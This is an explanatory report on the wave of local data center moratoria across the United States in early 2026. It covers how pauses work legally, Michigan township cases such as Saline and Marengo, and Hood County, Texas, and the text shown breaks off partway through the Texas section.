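# The wave of local data center moratoria in the United States in February 2026

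## What a data center moratorium is, and why so many came in early 2026

In February 2026, townships, cities and counties across the United States voted for moratoria on new data centers, which stop officials from accepting or deciding applications, usually for six months to a year. By 10 February, communities in at least 14 states had adopted one, according to the Texas Tribune. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) inventories local moratoria using about 4,400 documents. Its dated entries rose from 15 in December 2025 to 22 in January and 30 in February. The February entries come from nine states, led by Ohio (eight), Michigan (seven) and Georgia (five). These counts are rough because the inventory includes some proposals that had not passed and misses small townships that put no minutes online. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction,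 according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Residents gave much the same reasons from one state to the next: electricity demand, water, noise, lost farmland and higher household bills.

### What a data center is

A data center is any room or building that houses computing equipment. It holds servers, which store and process information, along with networking gear, equipment that protects the computers from power fluctuations, and machinery that controls temperature and humidity. A data center that serves a small business can fit in a closet, according to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026). The same guide uses "hyperscale" for centers with more than 5,000 servers and 10,000 to millions of square feet. Bommarito's threshold is 100 megawatts of power on a site of several hundred acres. Local ordinances set their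 own thresholds, so "hyperscale" has no fixed legal meaning.

Data centers ran websites and banking software for years without attracting much attention. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code, created demand for much larger ones. A hyperscale building draws 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times as much as a typical commercial building, by Bommarito's figures. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs a major cooling system. Evaporative cooling carries the heat off in water vapor. It saves electricity, but the centers that use the most water can need up to five million gallons a day. Air-cooled and closed-loop chillers need little or no water but use more electricity, so a developer who promises low water use is usually asking for more power. Operators also install backup generators, typically diesel or natural gas, to keep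 the computers running when the grid fails.

Power demand, measured in megawatts, is the figure that appears most often in these disputes. The average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average. One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) of constant demand therefore equals the demand of about 800 homes, and a 100-megawatt campus uses as much as about 80,000. A project proposed for Saline Township, Michigan, would need 1,400 megawatts, in a state whose power plants had a combined capacity of just over 32,000 megawatts in 2024. Household comparisons run somewhat high because few centers draw their full rated power every hour, but they do explain the alarm. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, describes one post that likened an 800-megawatt campus to a "new city" and put its demand at nearly five times that of all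 local homes, businesses and municipal facilities combined.

### Who decides what gets built

States, not the federal government, have general power over land use, and they hand most of it to local governments through zoning laws. A zoning ordinance divides a community into districts and lists the uses that each district allows. Some uses are allowed "by right," which means officials have little room to refuse a project if its plans meet the written standards. Others are special or conditional uses, which a planning commission or elected board reviews case by case and can approve with conditions.

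State agencies regulate other aspects of data centers. In Michigan, for example, the Public Service Commission regulates what the big utilities charge and another department regulates large water withdrawals, but the commission has no say over where a data center goes. The University of Michigan guide therefore calls zoning local governments' primary tool. This helps explain why people took complaints about electric bills to township boards, which do not set electric rates.

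State law determines whether a local government may suspend its own zoning rules. Under home rule, a locality can act unless the state forbids it, while under Dillon's Rule it has only the powers the state has granted. Many states mix the two. Michigan, for example, gives home rule to its cities and villages but applies Dillon's Rule to its townships. At least thirteen states have statutes on how to adopt a moratorium. California's requires a four-fifths vote and initially allows 45 days, while Minnesota's allows a year. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have ruled that localities there have no power to adopt moratoria. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully declare a blanket pause, so in March 2025 it instead ended by-right approval of data centers in key industrial districts.

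Most states have no moratorium statute, so local officials there rely on general zoning and police powers, meaning the authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Bommarito argues that moratoria appear where local governments have the authority to impose them. That fits Virginia, where pressure for moratoria was intense but local governments lacked the power to adopt them. It explains less about Ohio, Michigan and Georgia, the three most active states that February. None of them has an express statute, and local boards there acted even though their legal authority was uncertain.

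### How a moratorium works, step by step

A specific proposal usually prompts a moratorium. A developer applies to build a hyperscale campus, or residents hear that one is coming, and officials find that their zoning ordinance either does not mention data centers or allows them by right in the industrial district. Some boards act earlier, after watching a neighboring community go through this.

The city council, county board or township board then votes. It can pass an ordinance, which has the force of law and normally requires public notice and a hearing, or a resolution, which is quicker and less formal. However, courts in several states have held that only an ordinance can suspend an ordinance. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* lists what states nearly always require: a finding that the government needs time to study the use or finish new rules, a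 defined and limited duration, a nondiscriminatory scope, and a valid public purpose. But of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito examined, most of them about data centers, a quarter contained no findings and 59 percent did not define the use they paused.

Perkins Coie (2026), a law firm, puts the typical length of a moratorium at 45 days to one year. The median in Bommarito's sample is 365 days. Some are much longer. Harvey County, Kansas, voted in January 2026 for a pause through the end of 2028. Some ordinances end on a fixed date or when new rules take effect, whichever comes first, so that the pause doesn't last longer than needed. Only about one text in seven has such a clause.

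Moratoria also differ in what they stop. A freeze on applications keeps staff from accepting new ones, while a freeze on permits keeps them from approving projects that have already applied. About 22 percent of the texts suspend every kind of approval for data centers, and 21 percent name building permits; smaller shares name site plans, special use permits or rezonings. Local boards mostly can't control electricity service, but a utility can impose its own pause. AEP Ohio, a large electric utility, stopped taking new data center connections in 2023, in a freeze that lasted until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*.

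A moratorium's exemptions determine whether it applies to the project that prompted it. Fewer than a quarter of the moratorium texts include exemptions, which may cover projects with approved permits, centers already in operation, or applications filed before the vote. Tulsa, Oklahoma, for instance, let major projects already in the pipeline go ahead when it approved its moratorium in 2026, News From The States reported. Leaving out exemptions invites lawsuits from developers who claim vested rights, which protect a project from rules adopted after it has reached a certain stage.

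Planners then study how other communities regulate data centers, check whether local water, sewer, road and power systems could support one, and draft new zoning text. The drafts typically cover distances from property lines, generator noise, the placement of substations and construction traffic. About 65 percent of the moratorium texts include a promise to do this kind of work. The promise has legal weight, since the Minnesota Supreme Court held in 1976 that a local government must proceed promptly with the study that justifies its moratorium, and other courts have taken a similar view.

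A moratorium can lead to a new ordinance, be extended, be repealed early or expire. In March 2018, before the AI boom, East Wenatchee, Washington, adopted interim controls on cryptocurrency mining and data processing. It extended them that November, held workshops, consulted the local utility and in 2019 passed permanent standards on location, electrical capacity and noise. Bommarito checked 98 measures for extensions and recorded 17. The rules that follow a moratorium may matter more to developers than the delay because, as WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* points out, they govern every later project.

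### How it differs from a ban or a refusal

A permanent ban has no end date and needs no study. It changes the zoning ordinance through the full amendment process. Some states restrict such bans. Michigan law, with rare exceptions, forbids zoning that has the effect of "totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use." A moratorium can lead to a permanent ban. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet.

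When a local government refuses a project, it decides on one applicant under existing rules, and another developer can apply the next day. A moratorium covers every project of a given kind without judging any of them. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a single proposal so often prompts the vote. This is also a legal weakness, since a board that approves one campus and declares a pause as soon as a second developer applies may have to explain in court why it treated the two differently. A pause can also end a project without a refusal if the developer gives up waiting.

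### Why the pauses came when they did

The moratoria followed a boom in data center construction. Industry estimates put announced spending on data centers at more than $1 trillion for 2024 to 2029. Wincele (2026), in *Identifying Priority States for Data Center Regulation*, attributes the record construction largely to the AI boom and generous state tax incentives, which 36 states offered by early 2026. Developers needed large tracts of land near high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cable, and they increasingly found them in rural townships and outer suburbs that had never dealt with the industry. *Beyond PUE* (2026) cites an estimate that local resistance contributed to the delay or cancellation of $156 billion in projects during 2025. That figure is based on announced values, and some of those projects might not have gone ahead even without opposition.

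Most zoning codes predate hyperscale data centers and set no standards for their noise, water use or generators. A data center looks like a warehouse from the road, uses power like heavy industry, and may employ only 50 to 150 people once it opens, so it fits none of the usual zoning categories. Bommarito calls this gap the most commonly cited reason for a moratorium, but by the paper's own counts, about a third of the texts mention it, while roughly half mention environmental effects and roughly half mention energy. Worries about power and water drew crowds to the meetings, and the gap in the code gave boards a lawful reason to pause.

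Secrecy made those worries worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements while they assemble land and negotiate for power, so residents may first learn of a project when a rezoning request appears on an agenda, sometimes without the name of the company that will use the building. Contracts between utilities and data center developers are also frequently confidential, according to a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), a California Democrat. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, a theme combining community resistance and secrecy covers 35 percent of the opposing Reddit posts, though Reddit users don't represent the general public and some of the posts concern Canada. Some officials have since tried to address the secrecy. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published tips in May 2026 for recognizing a data center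 behind descriptions such as "light industrial," according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*. The governor of Illinois asked legislators for a law that would cover the industry's non-disclosure agreements, Heatmap reported.

By winter, local officials also had models to copy. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year pause in February 2025 that covered data centers, solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Clarke County, Iowa, followed in June with an indefinite pause, and Oldham County, Kentucky, and its city of La Grange adopted theirs the same year. In August, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first U.S. cities to halt data center construction for a year, according to News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year pause in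 November. Bommarito's inventory has six entries for 2024 and about sixty for 2025.

The early moratoria also put pressure on neighboring communities. A developer who meets a moratorium can look for land in the next township, which then faces a similar application and a similar public turnout. Officials also learn about moratoria in other counties from news coverage and from attorneys and planning consultants who work for several small governments. Bommarito infers this spread from clusters of dates and from officials' remarks. That evidence cannot distinguish imitation from the simpler explanation that developers approached many neighboring places at once, and both probably contributed.

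### The call for a national pause

On 8 December 2025 more than 230 environmental and other advocacy groups sent Congress a letter asking it to halt the approval and construction of new data centers nationwide until "adequate regulations" were in place (Food & Water Watch, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, 2025). The signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont later backed the idea.

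The letter warned that tripling the number of data centers within five years would require as much electricity as about 30 million households use and, for cooling alone, as much water as 18.5 million households use. It also attributed most of a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024 to data centers, a claim that researchers dispute. Some of its grounds were well outside zoning, such as the risk that AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, which a township board has no authority to consider.

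The list of signers suggests that the February votes were not a response to this appeal. About fifty of the groups were from New York. Local boards were adopting pauses much faster in Michigan and Georgia, but only two state groups from Michigan and three from Georgia signed. Those boards were mostly reacting to projects on their own agendas, and the wave had begun before the letter went out. The national campaign kept growing, and more than 520 organizations signed a second letter in June 2026, aimed at hyperscale centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

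## Michigan's township and city pauses

Local boards in Michigan began pausing data centers in mid-2025. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, adopted a one-year moratorium that June after a bitcoin mine in nearby Dafter Township set off a dispute over noise, according to the inventory *Michigan Moratoria* (2026). Manchester Township followed in October and Howell Township in November. By the summer of 2026, more than fifty townships and cities had adopted pauses, and boards were still voting for new ones that November.

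### How many places paused

Published totals for Michigan are hard to compare because each outlet counted something different. In early February 2026 Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, counted at least 19 communities that had passed or proposed a moratorium. On 20 February WKAR (2026), the public radio station in East Lansing, also counted 19, but included only moratoria in force. A week later WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) reported at least 27 and named 25 that WKAR reporters had confirmed.

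Only one of the 25 votes, in Big Rapids Township, dates from after 20 February, so the apparent one-week rush was mostly the station catching up with older votes. Seventeen of the 25 came in January or February and eight in 2025. The list was incomplete. It left out Genoa Township, which voted on 2 February, and Marengo Township, which voted on 24 February, and it put Ann Arbor Township among the places still to be confirmed.

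On 28 April, Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026) reported a total of 51 cities and townships, together covering nearly 1,500 square miles, about the area of Rhode Island. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* put the total at 52 or more by 29 June. That figure counts every community that had enacted a moratorium, so it may include places whose pause had already ended.

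The newest statewide figure is far higher. In spring 2026, the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) surveyed officials from 1,328 local governments. CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* reports that 39 percent of those who answered had a moratorium on large-scale data centers and another 33 percent were considering one. In the questionnaire, *Michigan Public Policy Survey (MPPS) Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), CLOSUP told governments that do not plan or zone to skip the question, and it used a low threshold for "large-scale," 10,000 square feet. Even if only half of the 1,328 governments answered, 39 percent would mean about 260 moratoria, five times the press total.

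The CLOSUP survey can't give an exact number of moratoria because some officials may have counted an informal hold as one. But press totals depend on which votes reporters hear about. French (2026) reported the CLOSUP results for Bridge Michigan in September, in *Survey*, and still gave a figure of "at least 18" communities that had voted for or proposed a pause.

Pauses were most common in southeast Michigan, where 64 percent of the governments that answered had one, compared with 11 percent in the northern Lower Peninsula. They were also more common in urban places (74 percent) than in rural ones (32 percent). Only 12 percent of rural officials told CLOSUP that the benefits of data centers outweighed the costs, compared with 40 percent of urban officials, so dislike of data centers doesn't explain the urban-rural gap. The difference probably has more to do with staffing and location, since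 larger governments are more likely to have planners and attorneys, and many of the early proposals were near Detroit and Ann Arbor.

### Why developers came to Michigan

In December 2024, state legislators narrowly approved a tax exemption for large data centers. A developer who invests at least $250 million, employs 30 people and meets some other conditions is exempt from the state's 6 percent sales and use taxes through at least 2050. Bridge Michigan estimated that the exemption could save hundreds of millions of dollars per facility. Operators replace their servers often, so the savings continue long after construction ends. Within months, local officials were calling the Michigan Municipal League, an association of local governments, to ask what to do about the companies that had contacted them.

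Michigan has a cool climate, plentiful fresh water and cheap farmland. At least 30 AI-related data center projects were complete or under way by June, according to a count that Michigan Public took from The Gander, a local news outlet.

The electricity figures alarmed people most. WKAR reported that projects seeking power from DTE, the main electric utility in southeast Michigan, could together need the output of six nuclear plants the size of Palisades, in the southwest of the state. That total includes projects still under discussion, so much of the demand may never appear. But the data center in Saline Township was already going ahead, and it alone would add demand equal to about a quarter of DTE's current load.

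### The Saline Township suit

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people southwest of Ann Arbor. Related Digital, a data center developer launched by the real estate firm Related Companies, wanted to build a data center on 575 acres of farmland there and needed the township to rezone the land. On 10 September 2025 the township board voted four to one against the rezoning. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it. Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued.

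The plaintiffs accused Saline Township of exclusionary zoning, which Michigan law forbids. Because the township had no industrial areas, they could argue that it was excluding a lawful business from the whole township, not just from one farm. David Landry, an attorney representing the township for its insurer, told residents that such a claim is hard to disprove without evidence of severe harm to local infrastructure. He also said the plaintiffs could cite a need for data centers outside the township, perhaps anywhere in Washtenaw County, The Sun Times News reported.

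The township attorney, Fred Lucas, warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money. According to the environmental news site Planet Detroit (2025), he mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently lost a zoning dispute and faced a $50 million judgment, an outcome he called rare but not impossible. Winning the lawsuit would not have prevented the owners from developing the land later, even as a data center.

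By 2 October the board had voted to settle. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reported that only the supervisor, Jim Marion, did not approve. Lucas said nobody should take the vote as support for the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). On 15 October the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce.

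Under its terms, the developer may build on 250 acres but not expand further, must keep noise to 55 decibels, can't use water-intensive cooling and must set aside money to dismantle the facility. The developer also promised to repair neighbors' wells if its operations dry them out. Planet Detroit (2025) listed payments of $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) puts the farmland payment at only $2 million and adds that the payments depend on the township approving a property tax exemption.

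Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils." He hoped having one industrial site would protect the township from further claims of exclusion. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have asked for much more or refused to settle. Another resident, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to intervene in the case, arguing that trustees had agreed to the settlement without a proper public vote. A county judge turned her down on 20 February 2026, according to WEMU's *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected* (2026). Construction had begun by then. She and other residents had filed a separate complaint on 28 January, according to Planet Detroit.

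Because the township settled, no court decided whether its refusal was illegal. Other boards still learned that they could be sued within two days of refusing a project, and that a township with no rules for data centers bargains from a weak position. A zoning ordinance could have imposed several of the settlement's terms from the start, such as the limits on noise and cooling. By mid-February the city of Saline and the nearby townships of Lodi, York and Pittsfield all had pauses. According to *Michigan Moratoria*, Lenox Township paused partly because of the risk of an exclusionary-zoning claim, and York partly because of doubts about whether its zoning would stand up in court.

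### Why the law favors a pause over a refusal

Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that officials new to data centers usually ask whether they can just say no. They often can't, because of Section 207 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. Michigan has had a rule like this since 1978, when legislators wanted to stop local governments from shutting out low-income housing, mainly mobile home parks.

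A developer who brings such a claim must show that the ordinance or decision has the effect of a total ban. Keeping data centers off one site is not enough if they can go elsewhere in the township. The developer must also show that the community or the surrounding area needs data centers and that the community has suitable land for them.

As of September 2026, nobody had directly litigated whether anyone "needs" a hyperscale data center nearby, so the question remains open. Michael Homier, an attorney who advises local governments, asked whether Michigan has a demonstrated need for the centers or is getting them only because of the tax breaks. The Citizens Research Council, a nonpartisan policy group, points out that data travel at close to the speed of light, so a center hundreds of miles away could serve the same users. A township could win a test case, but it would have to pay for the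 litigation, and Saline Township decided not to.

A pause is easier to defend because it is temporary. Michigan has no moratorium statute, but its courts have upheld pauses that were reasonably short and adopted in good faith to protect the public from specific harms, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan. A reasonable length depends on how long it takes to research and draft new rules. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities on these rules, told Michigan Public that six months to a year is a tight timetable for the work but generally holds up in court.

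During a pause, a community normally reviews its master plan first, because every Michigan community that zones must have one. It then revises its zoning ordinance to say which districts may have data centers, of what size and on what conditions. This offers a way around the problem in Saline Township, because a board that allows data centers in an industrial district, under strict standards, has a much better answer to a charge of total exclusion when it keeps them off farmland. For this reason, townships in Branch County, on the Indiana border, were moving from talk of bans to strict zoning by July, according to *State and local communities wrangle over data centers* (Briscoe, 2026).

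Kathryn Stegink, a Grand Rapids attorney, told Bridge Michigan that limits on noise, height, acreage and lighting can make a place unappealing to developers, but that officials must take care that these limits don't amount to exclusion. The Citizens Research Council similarly warns against using moratoria to delay projects indefinitely. It concedes that this might work, however, because the state's grid has room for only a limited number of hyperscale centers and proposals should slow once that room is gone.

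Developers have begun to challenge the moratoria in court. One suit challenges a moratorium in Wixom, a Detroit suburb. In August 2026 two companies, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty, filed a federal suit against Gibraltar, a city south of Detroit, claiming that its moratorium had unlawfully stopped their application (Petrus 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100-megawatt data center on the former McLouth Steel site (Allnutt 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). The location may be awkward for the city, because Homier and others say data centers belong on old industrial land.

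### One ordinance, clause by clause

Marengo Township, in Calhoun County in southern Michigan, adopted its pause on 24 February 2026 by five votes to none. Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) is less than three pages long.

Marengo Township's moratorium opens with recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which a board gives its reasons. According to these, the township's zoning ordinance neither defines data centers nor regulates anything similar, their water use, energy use and noise may call for new rules, and without rules a center could end up in the wrong place. The board expected its study to take several months. A judge would look to the recitals for evidence of good faith, but they are quite general and contain nothing about Marengo's own wells, roads or power lines.

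Section 2 defines a data center as a facility used primarily to store, manage, process and transmit digital data, and lists generators, water cooling and substations as possible components. The definition sets no minimum size, so the pause applies to small server buildings as well as hyperscale campuses. The Citizens Research Council advises against a pause this broad because it believes a moratorium on all data centers may not survive a legal challenge and could turn away small, harmless investments.

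For one year, Section 3 bars the township from permitting, considering or approving any data center and bars anyone from building or installing one. It has no exemption for approved projects. The board can extend the pause by resolution, with no limit on the number or length of extensions. The section sets the term as one year "or" until new regulations are in place, without making clear which date governs.

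Sections 4 and 5 are routine. They keep the rest of the ordinance in force if a court strikes down one part, and they repeal any conflicting ordinances.

Section 6 lets landowners seek a waiver, but only after the board has extended the pause. An owner must apply in writing and prove at a public hearing that the extension causes "immediate and irreparable harm." The board may then waive the pause as far as necessary to prevent that harm. No waiver is available in the first year, which fits Patterson's view that a pause of up to a year is fairly safe.

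Under Section 7, the ordinance took effect on publication. A local newspaper, *The Morning Star*, published the summary on 6 March, so the pause began ten days after the vote. The ordinance doesn't assign the study to anyone or set a date for a draft.

Big Rapids Township had voted a day earlier for a pause with the same terms: it lasts one year, it can be extended by resolution, and a waiver becomes available only after an extension. Manchester Township's October 2025 ordinance has the same title as Marengo's. The three townships are in different parts of the state, so their boards probably worked from a shared template. These similarities are stronger evidence than matching dates would be that attorneys and consultants helped spread the pauses.

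### Places with a project and places without one

In Howell Township, between Detroit and Lansing, a developer wanted to rezone more than 1,000 acres for a roughly $1 billion data center campus linked to Meta. Tim Boal, a township board member, told Bridge Michigan that he had never seen such a backlash in six years of local government. The board adopted a six-month moratorium on 20 November 2025. In December the developers withdrew their request, saying they would honor the moratorium and give the township time to write its rules. The Citizens Research Council cites Howell as a case in which a moratorium deterred a developer who wanted rapid approval. Public opposition would have slowed the project anyway, so the moratorium may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

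York Township, south of Ann Arbor, acted while a 412-acre project was still a prospect. The project was tied to the developer Sansone Group, and Toyota owned the land. The township board voted on 12 February for a six-month pause, with a possible six-month extension. Springfield Township, northwest of Detroit, adopted its pause in December 2025, days before officials met developers interested in an 84-acre site, Planet Detroit (2026) reported.

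An active data center proposal does not always lead to a pause. In May, the board of Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, voted down a pause while Microsoft was seeking to build in a business park there. That same week, Meridian Township, near Lansing, adopted a six-month pause with no project pending, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026).

Like Meridian, many communities acted in advance. Ann Arbor Township's board voted for a 12-month pause on 16 February, although nobody had approached the township and there were no rumors of a project (Meerschaert, 2026, *Ann Arbor Township passes 12-month moratorium on data centers*). The board set up a subcommittee to review the master plan and zoning ordinance and report in about nine months. Sterling Heights, a large Detroit suburb, adopted a 12-month pause on 4 February. Development requests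 were rising across the region, and the city's zoning dated from 1978.

Hayes Township, on Lake Michigan near Charlevoix, had no data center proposals when its board voted unanimously for a 180-day pause. Its supervisor, Bill Conklin, wasn't sure that the township had a large enough industrial or commercial site. But the closed Big Rock Point nuclear plant is in the township, and some people at the board's meeting feared that a company might restart it to power a data center. WKAR and *Michigan Moratoria* date the vote to 10 February, but Interlochen Public Radio's *Charlevoix-area township passes data center moratorium* (2026), which drew on the meeting's livestream, dates the meeting to Monday 9 February.

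The draft before the Hayes board had two exemptions, one by petition and one for owners who could show that the pause left their property with no viable economic use. Conklin explained that they were meant to head off claims of an unconstitutional taking, though he thought such claims unlikely. Residents saw the exemptions as loopholes, and the board struck both. No developer was waiting, so this did the township no immediate harm, but it removed a safeguard that Marengo kept for extensions.

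An early moratorium doesn't block projects that already have development rights. Genoa Township, next to Howell, had no pending applications when it adopted a six-month moratorium on 2 February, but an earlier development agreement allowed a 200,000-square-foot data center on one site. The board exempted that site because the township's lawyers advised that including it would violate state law (Mathews, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township*).

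### What communities did with the time

Mason, a small city south of Lansing, was the first to end its pause. Its council adopted the pause on 6 January and set it to end by 15 March, or sooner if the city passed Ordinance 266, which would create M-3, a new zoning district for technology businesses. Mayor Russell Whipple was open to data centers and saw them as a potential source of revenue. The council passed the ordinance and lifted the pause on 3 February.

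Residents then circulated a petition against the new district. City officials were checking the signatures by 20 February, and the petition suspended the ordinance. The council later repealed the ordinance by four votes to two, the same margin by which it had adopted the pause. At the end of April Mason had no replacement, so the zoning gap that the pause was supposed to fill had returned. The council had used the pause for its legal purpose, to write rules that allowed data centers somewhere in the city, but many residents had wanted to keep them out.

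After nearly three hours of public comment, the board of Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, adopted a six-month pause on new data center applications, through 8 September. The pause came too late for Project Flex, the planned 1.8-million-square-foot complex that people were angry about, because the planning commission had already given it preliminary approval. Michigan Public dates the vote to May, but *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (Rajkovic, 2026) reported it on 3 March, the day after the meeting, so the May date appears to be a mistake. The township attorney said the measure also instructed the planning commission and its consultants to review the ordinances on land, water and energy. One trustee thought it was optimistic to expect that work to be finished in six months.

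Ypsilanti Township, east of Ann Arbor, could not use zoning to pause the $1.2 billion computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, because state universities are exempt from local zoning. The laboratory would use part of the center for nuclear weapons research. At the township's request, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority voted on 22 April to stop supplying or promising water and sewer service to large and mid-size data centers for 12 months while it studies its system. The ban also covers AI and high-performance computing facilities, so the university can't avoid it by calling the project something other than a data center.

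Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* reports that the university's data center could use up to 500,000 gallons a day, and another proposed for Augusta Township 1 million. Together that is about a third of the 4 to 5 million gallons a day that the utility estimates its wastewater plant has to spare. The township supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, who also sits on the utility's board, gave a stronger warning, saying that two large data centers could use up its capacity "just like that." The utility's last wastewater plan dates from 2018, so its estimate may be out of date, which is one reason for the study.

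In August the township also adopted a six-month pause on large utility structures (Braddock, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*). The pause was meant to delay the power equipment that the university's project needs (Gardner, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center*). Both measures can slow the project, but neither lets the township refuse it.

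Elsewhere, drafting took longer than the first pauses allowed. Genoa Township's manager said in February that staff were well under way with a draft, but in August the board used its one six-month extension, according to WHMI's *Genoa Township Board Extends Data Center Moratorium*. East Lansing extended its pause the same month. *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes* (Roth, 2026) reported that Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would avoid the backlash in neighboring communities by proposing stricter zoning from the start. Williamstown Township adopted a one-year pause in February and postponed its draft rules in August, according to Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026).

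Some drafts were further along. Springfield Township discussed allowing small data centers by right in some districts and treating hyperscale ones as a special use in one industrial district. Clark Township's draft would reportedly ban commercial data centers and allow only small ones that serve another business, which could lead to a claim like the one Saline Township faced. In July the planning commission of Girard Township, in Branch County, unanimously approved a data center ordinance.

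The February pauses in Hayes, Lodi and York townships were due to expire in August unless their boards renewed them, and Lyon's in September. Those in the cities of Sterling Heights and South Lyon and the townships of Ann Arbor, Big Rapids and Marengo run until February or March 2027 unless officials end them sooner. Manchester's runs until October 2027 or until the township adopts its regulations.

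More Michigan municipalities adopted pauses later in 2026. In July Lansing, the state capital, stopped considering data center proposals until 25 January 2027 (Nelson, 2026, *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*). In August Garfield Township, near Traverse City, adopted a one-year pause that put a small data center proposal on hold, after first writing a formal procedure for moratoria. Its supervisor, Joe McManus, said that other municipalities had adopted "knee-jerk" pauses and were losing in court (Milligan, 2026, *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*). In November Richland Township, near Kalamazoo, paused both data centers and battery storage (Penn, 2026, *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers*), and Alpena Township, on Lake Huron, adopted a one-year data center pause (The Alpena News, 2026, *Alpena Township approves one-year data center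 moratorium*).

Oshtemo Township, also near Kalamazoo, may keep its moratorium for longer than most. On 24 November its board gave initial approval to extending it through 2027, with a final vote due on 8 December, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026). The planning commission recommended the extension on 3 December. If the board adopts it, the pause will last well over a year, longer than the period Patterson described as generally defensible.

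## The pause that Hood County, Texas, rejected twice

In February 2026 the governing board of Hood County, a rural county about an hour southwest of Fort Worth, twice rejected a six-month pause on industrial development, including data centers. Both votes were three to two, and came after members of the majority argued that a Texas county has no authority to adopt such a pause. Michigan's townships paused data centers by suspending zoning powers that state law clearly gives them, but most Texas counties have no such powers.

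The board is officially called the commissioners court, though it isn't a court of law. Its members are four commissioners and the county judge, Ron Massingill, who leads it. All five are Republicans. Massingill, Kevin Andrews and Jack Wilson opposed the pause both times, while Dave Eagle and Nannette Samuelson supported it.

### The projects and the bitcoin mine

Hood County has about 62,000 people. By June 2026, developers had proposed eight data centers there on more than 7,600 acres, The Texas Tribune reported. Fort Worth Weekly counted nine in August. Cheap land, fiber-optic lines, available power and the lack of local rules attracted developers. Texas cities can zone land but counties generally can't, so developers who build outside city limits avoid most local review. According to the Tribune's analysis, nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas are outside city limits, compared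 with 12 percent of existing ones.

Comanche Circle drew the most opposition. Sailfish, a Florida company, wants to build it near the Comanche Peak nuclear plant and a few miles from Dinosaur Valley State Park. In February the Texas Tribune described the project as nine data center campuses on roughly 2,600 acres, with a combined capacity of up to 5 gigawatts, more than three times the demand of the project in Saline Township, Michigan. The figures were lower in June, when the Tribune put the site at 2,100 acres and Sailfish said that Comanche Circle and two smaller Sailfish projects could together use up to 3 gigawatts. Some of the power would come from a new gas plant on the site.

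Estimates of the water use vary even more. Residents warned of up to 1 million gallons a day. According to the minutes of a local water district meeting, Sailfish asked for 150,000 gallons a day, about what 500 homes use, plus a one-time 95 million gallons to flush and fill the system. Ryan Hughes, the founder of Sailfish, later told the Tribune that the daily figure was wrong and that his three projects combined would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. He also said that two nearby golf courses use more water per acre. But a project that covers thousands of acres can use less water per acre than a golf course and still use more overall, and his estimate for the three projects counts only groundwater.

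Commissioners often had little information about the proposals. In July 2025 they voted 3-1 for a letter supporting "Project Patriot," a large investment that would bring 60 permanent jobs, though nobody told them it was a data center. An economic development official from Granbury, the county seat, said a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from answering their questions. Granbury later annexed the site. The other seven proposals went to the county as concept plans, the early development plans the county reviews before a project can go ahead. Only one included an estimate of power use, and five included projections of water use.

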